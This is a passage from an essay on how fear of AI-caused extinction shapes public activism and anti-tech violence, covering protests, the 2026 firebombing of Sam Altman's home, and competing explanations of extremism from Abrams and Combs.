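Warnings of extinction have produced some determined activism. In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. The next month the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed. The staff letter of July 2026 and the politicians' responses that September came from people with more power to act on their fears.

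Fear has led to much less action among the wider public. In June 2026, only about one in 14 of the American voters who expected extinction named AI as one of their top two issues. They resemble Fiske's typical American, who expected to die in a nuclear war and did nothing about it. This may be because people feel helpless, or because they hold the belief too loosely to act on it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking the same people whether they think anything would help.

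The November successes of candidates who backed regulation do not show how predictions of catastrophe affect hope and action. Voters were also angry about data centres, and residents can win a local planning dispute over one.

### The attack on Altman's home

At its worst, fear may lead to violence. On 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors charged a Texas man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, with attempted murder and attempted arson, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, The Wall Street Journal, 2026). Officers had found a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty.

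Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that the language of catastrophe is part of the cause of such violence. People who think the end is near, in Abrams's view, tolerate more risk and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. The Islamic State used a vision of the last days in this way, and white supremacists who want to hasten the collapse of society do something similar. Before the attack, Moreno-Gama had told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a group linked to six deaths whose leader had come to see AI as a threat to humanity.

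Abrams starts each example with violent people and looks back at what they believed. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and almost none of them have attacked anybody, so apocalyptic belief by itself is a very poor predictor of violence. Other things may have mattered in this case. New details about the accused man's mental health emerged at a July hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that the police were looking for a woman who might have helped him.

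Even a tiny effect on each listener can matter when the audience is very large. If warnings convinced another 50 million people that AI would probably kill them, and one in ten million of those people turned to violence, there would be five more attackers. No experiment of ordinary size could detect such an effect, so the lack of statistical evidence is a weak defence for the people giving the warnings.

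Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports a different view, that promoters of AI create desperation when they describe its spread as both disruptive and inevitable. Some support comes from research on other conflicts. *Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (Tausch, Becker and colleagues, 2011) surveyed Muslims in India and Britain and German students who opposed tuition fees. People who thought peaceful action could work were more willing to take part in it, and those who thought it could not were more inclined to support extreme measures. This is only a correlation, but it fits the view Combs reports better than Abrams's, because extremism went with a sense of having no other way.

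The two explanations are compatible. Executives who say in the same interview that superintelligence might kill everyone and that nobody can stop it present their listeners with a great threat and no way to act against it. Someone who warns of the same danger and asks people to call their representative at least offers them a peaceful way to act.

MIRI's argument also doesn't support such attacks. If only a worldwide halt would prevent catastrophe, injuring the head of one company would achieve nothing, because its competitors would carry on, and it would discredit the people asking for a treaty. A frightened person may not reason that far, so people who warn of extinction have good reason to explain this openly and often.

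Abrams wants AI leaders to be transparent about risk and to base what they say on "facts and not fear". The essay shows how hard this is to apply. Abrams counts Anthropic's call to slow AI development, so that people would not lose control of it, among the apocalyptic narratives, but then quotes Anthropic's chief executive as a model of sobriety. A researcher who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction cannot report this without frightening some people. Not every threat results from such warnings, however. Ellis and colleagues describe a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name and then allegedly threatened employees' children to punish what he said was a theft.
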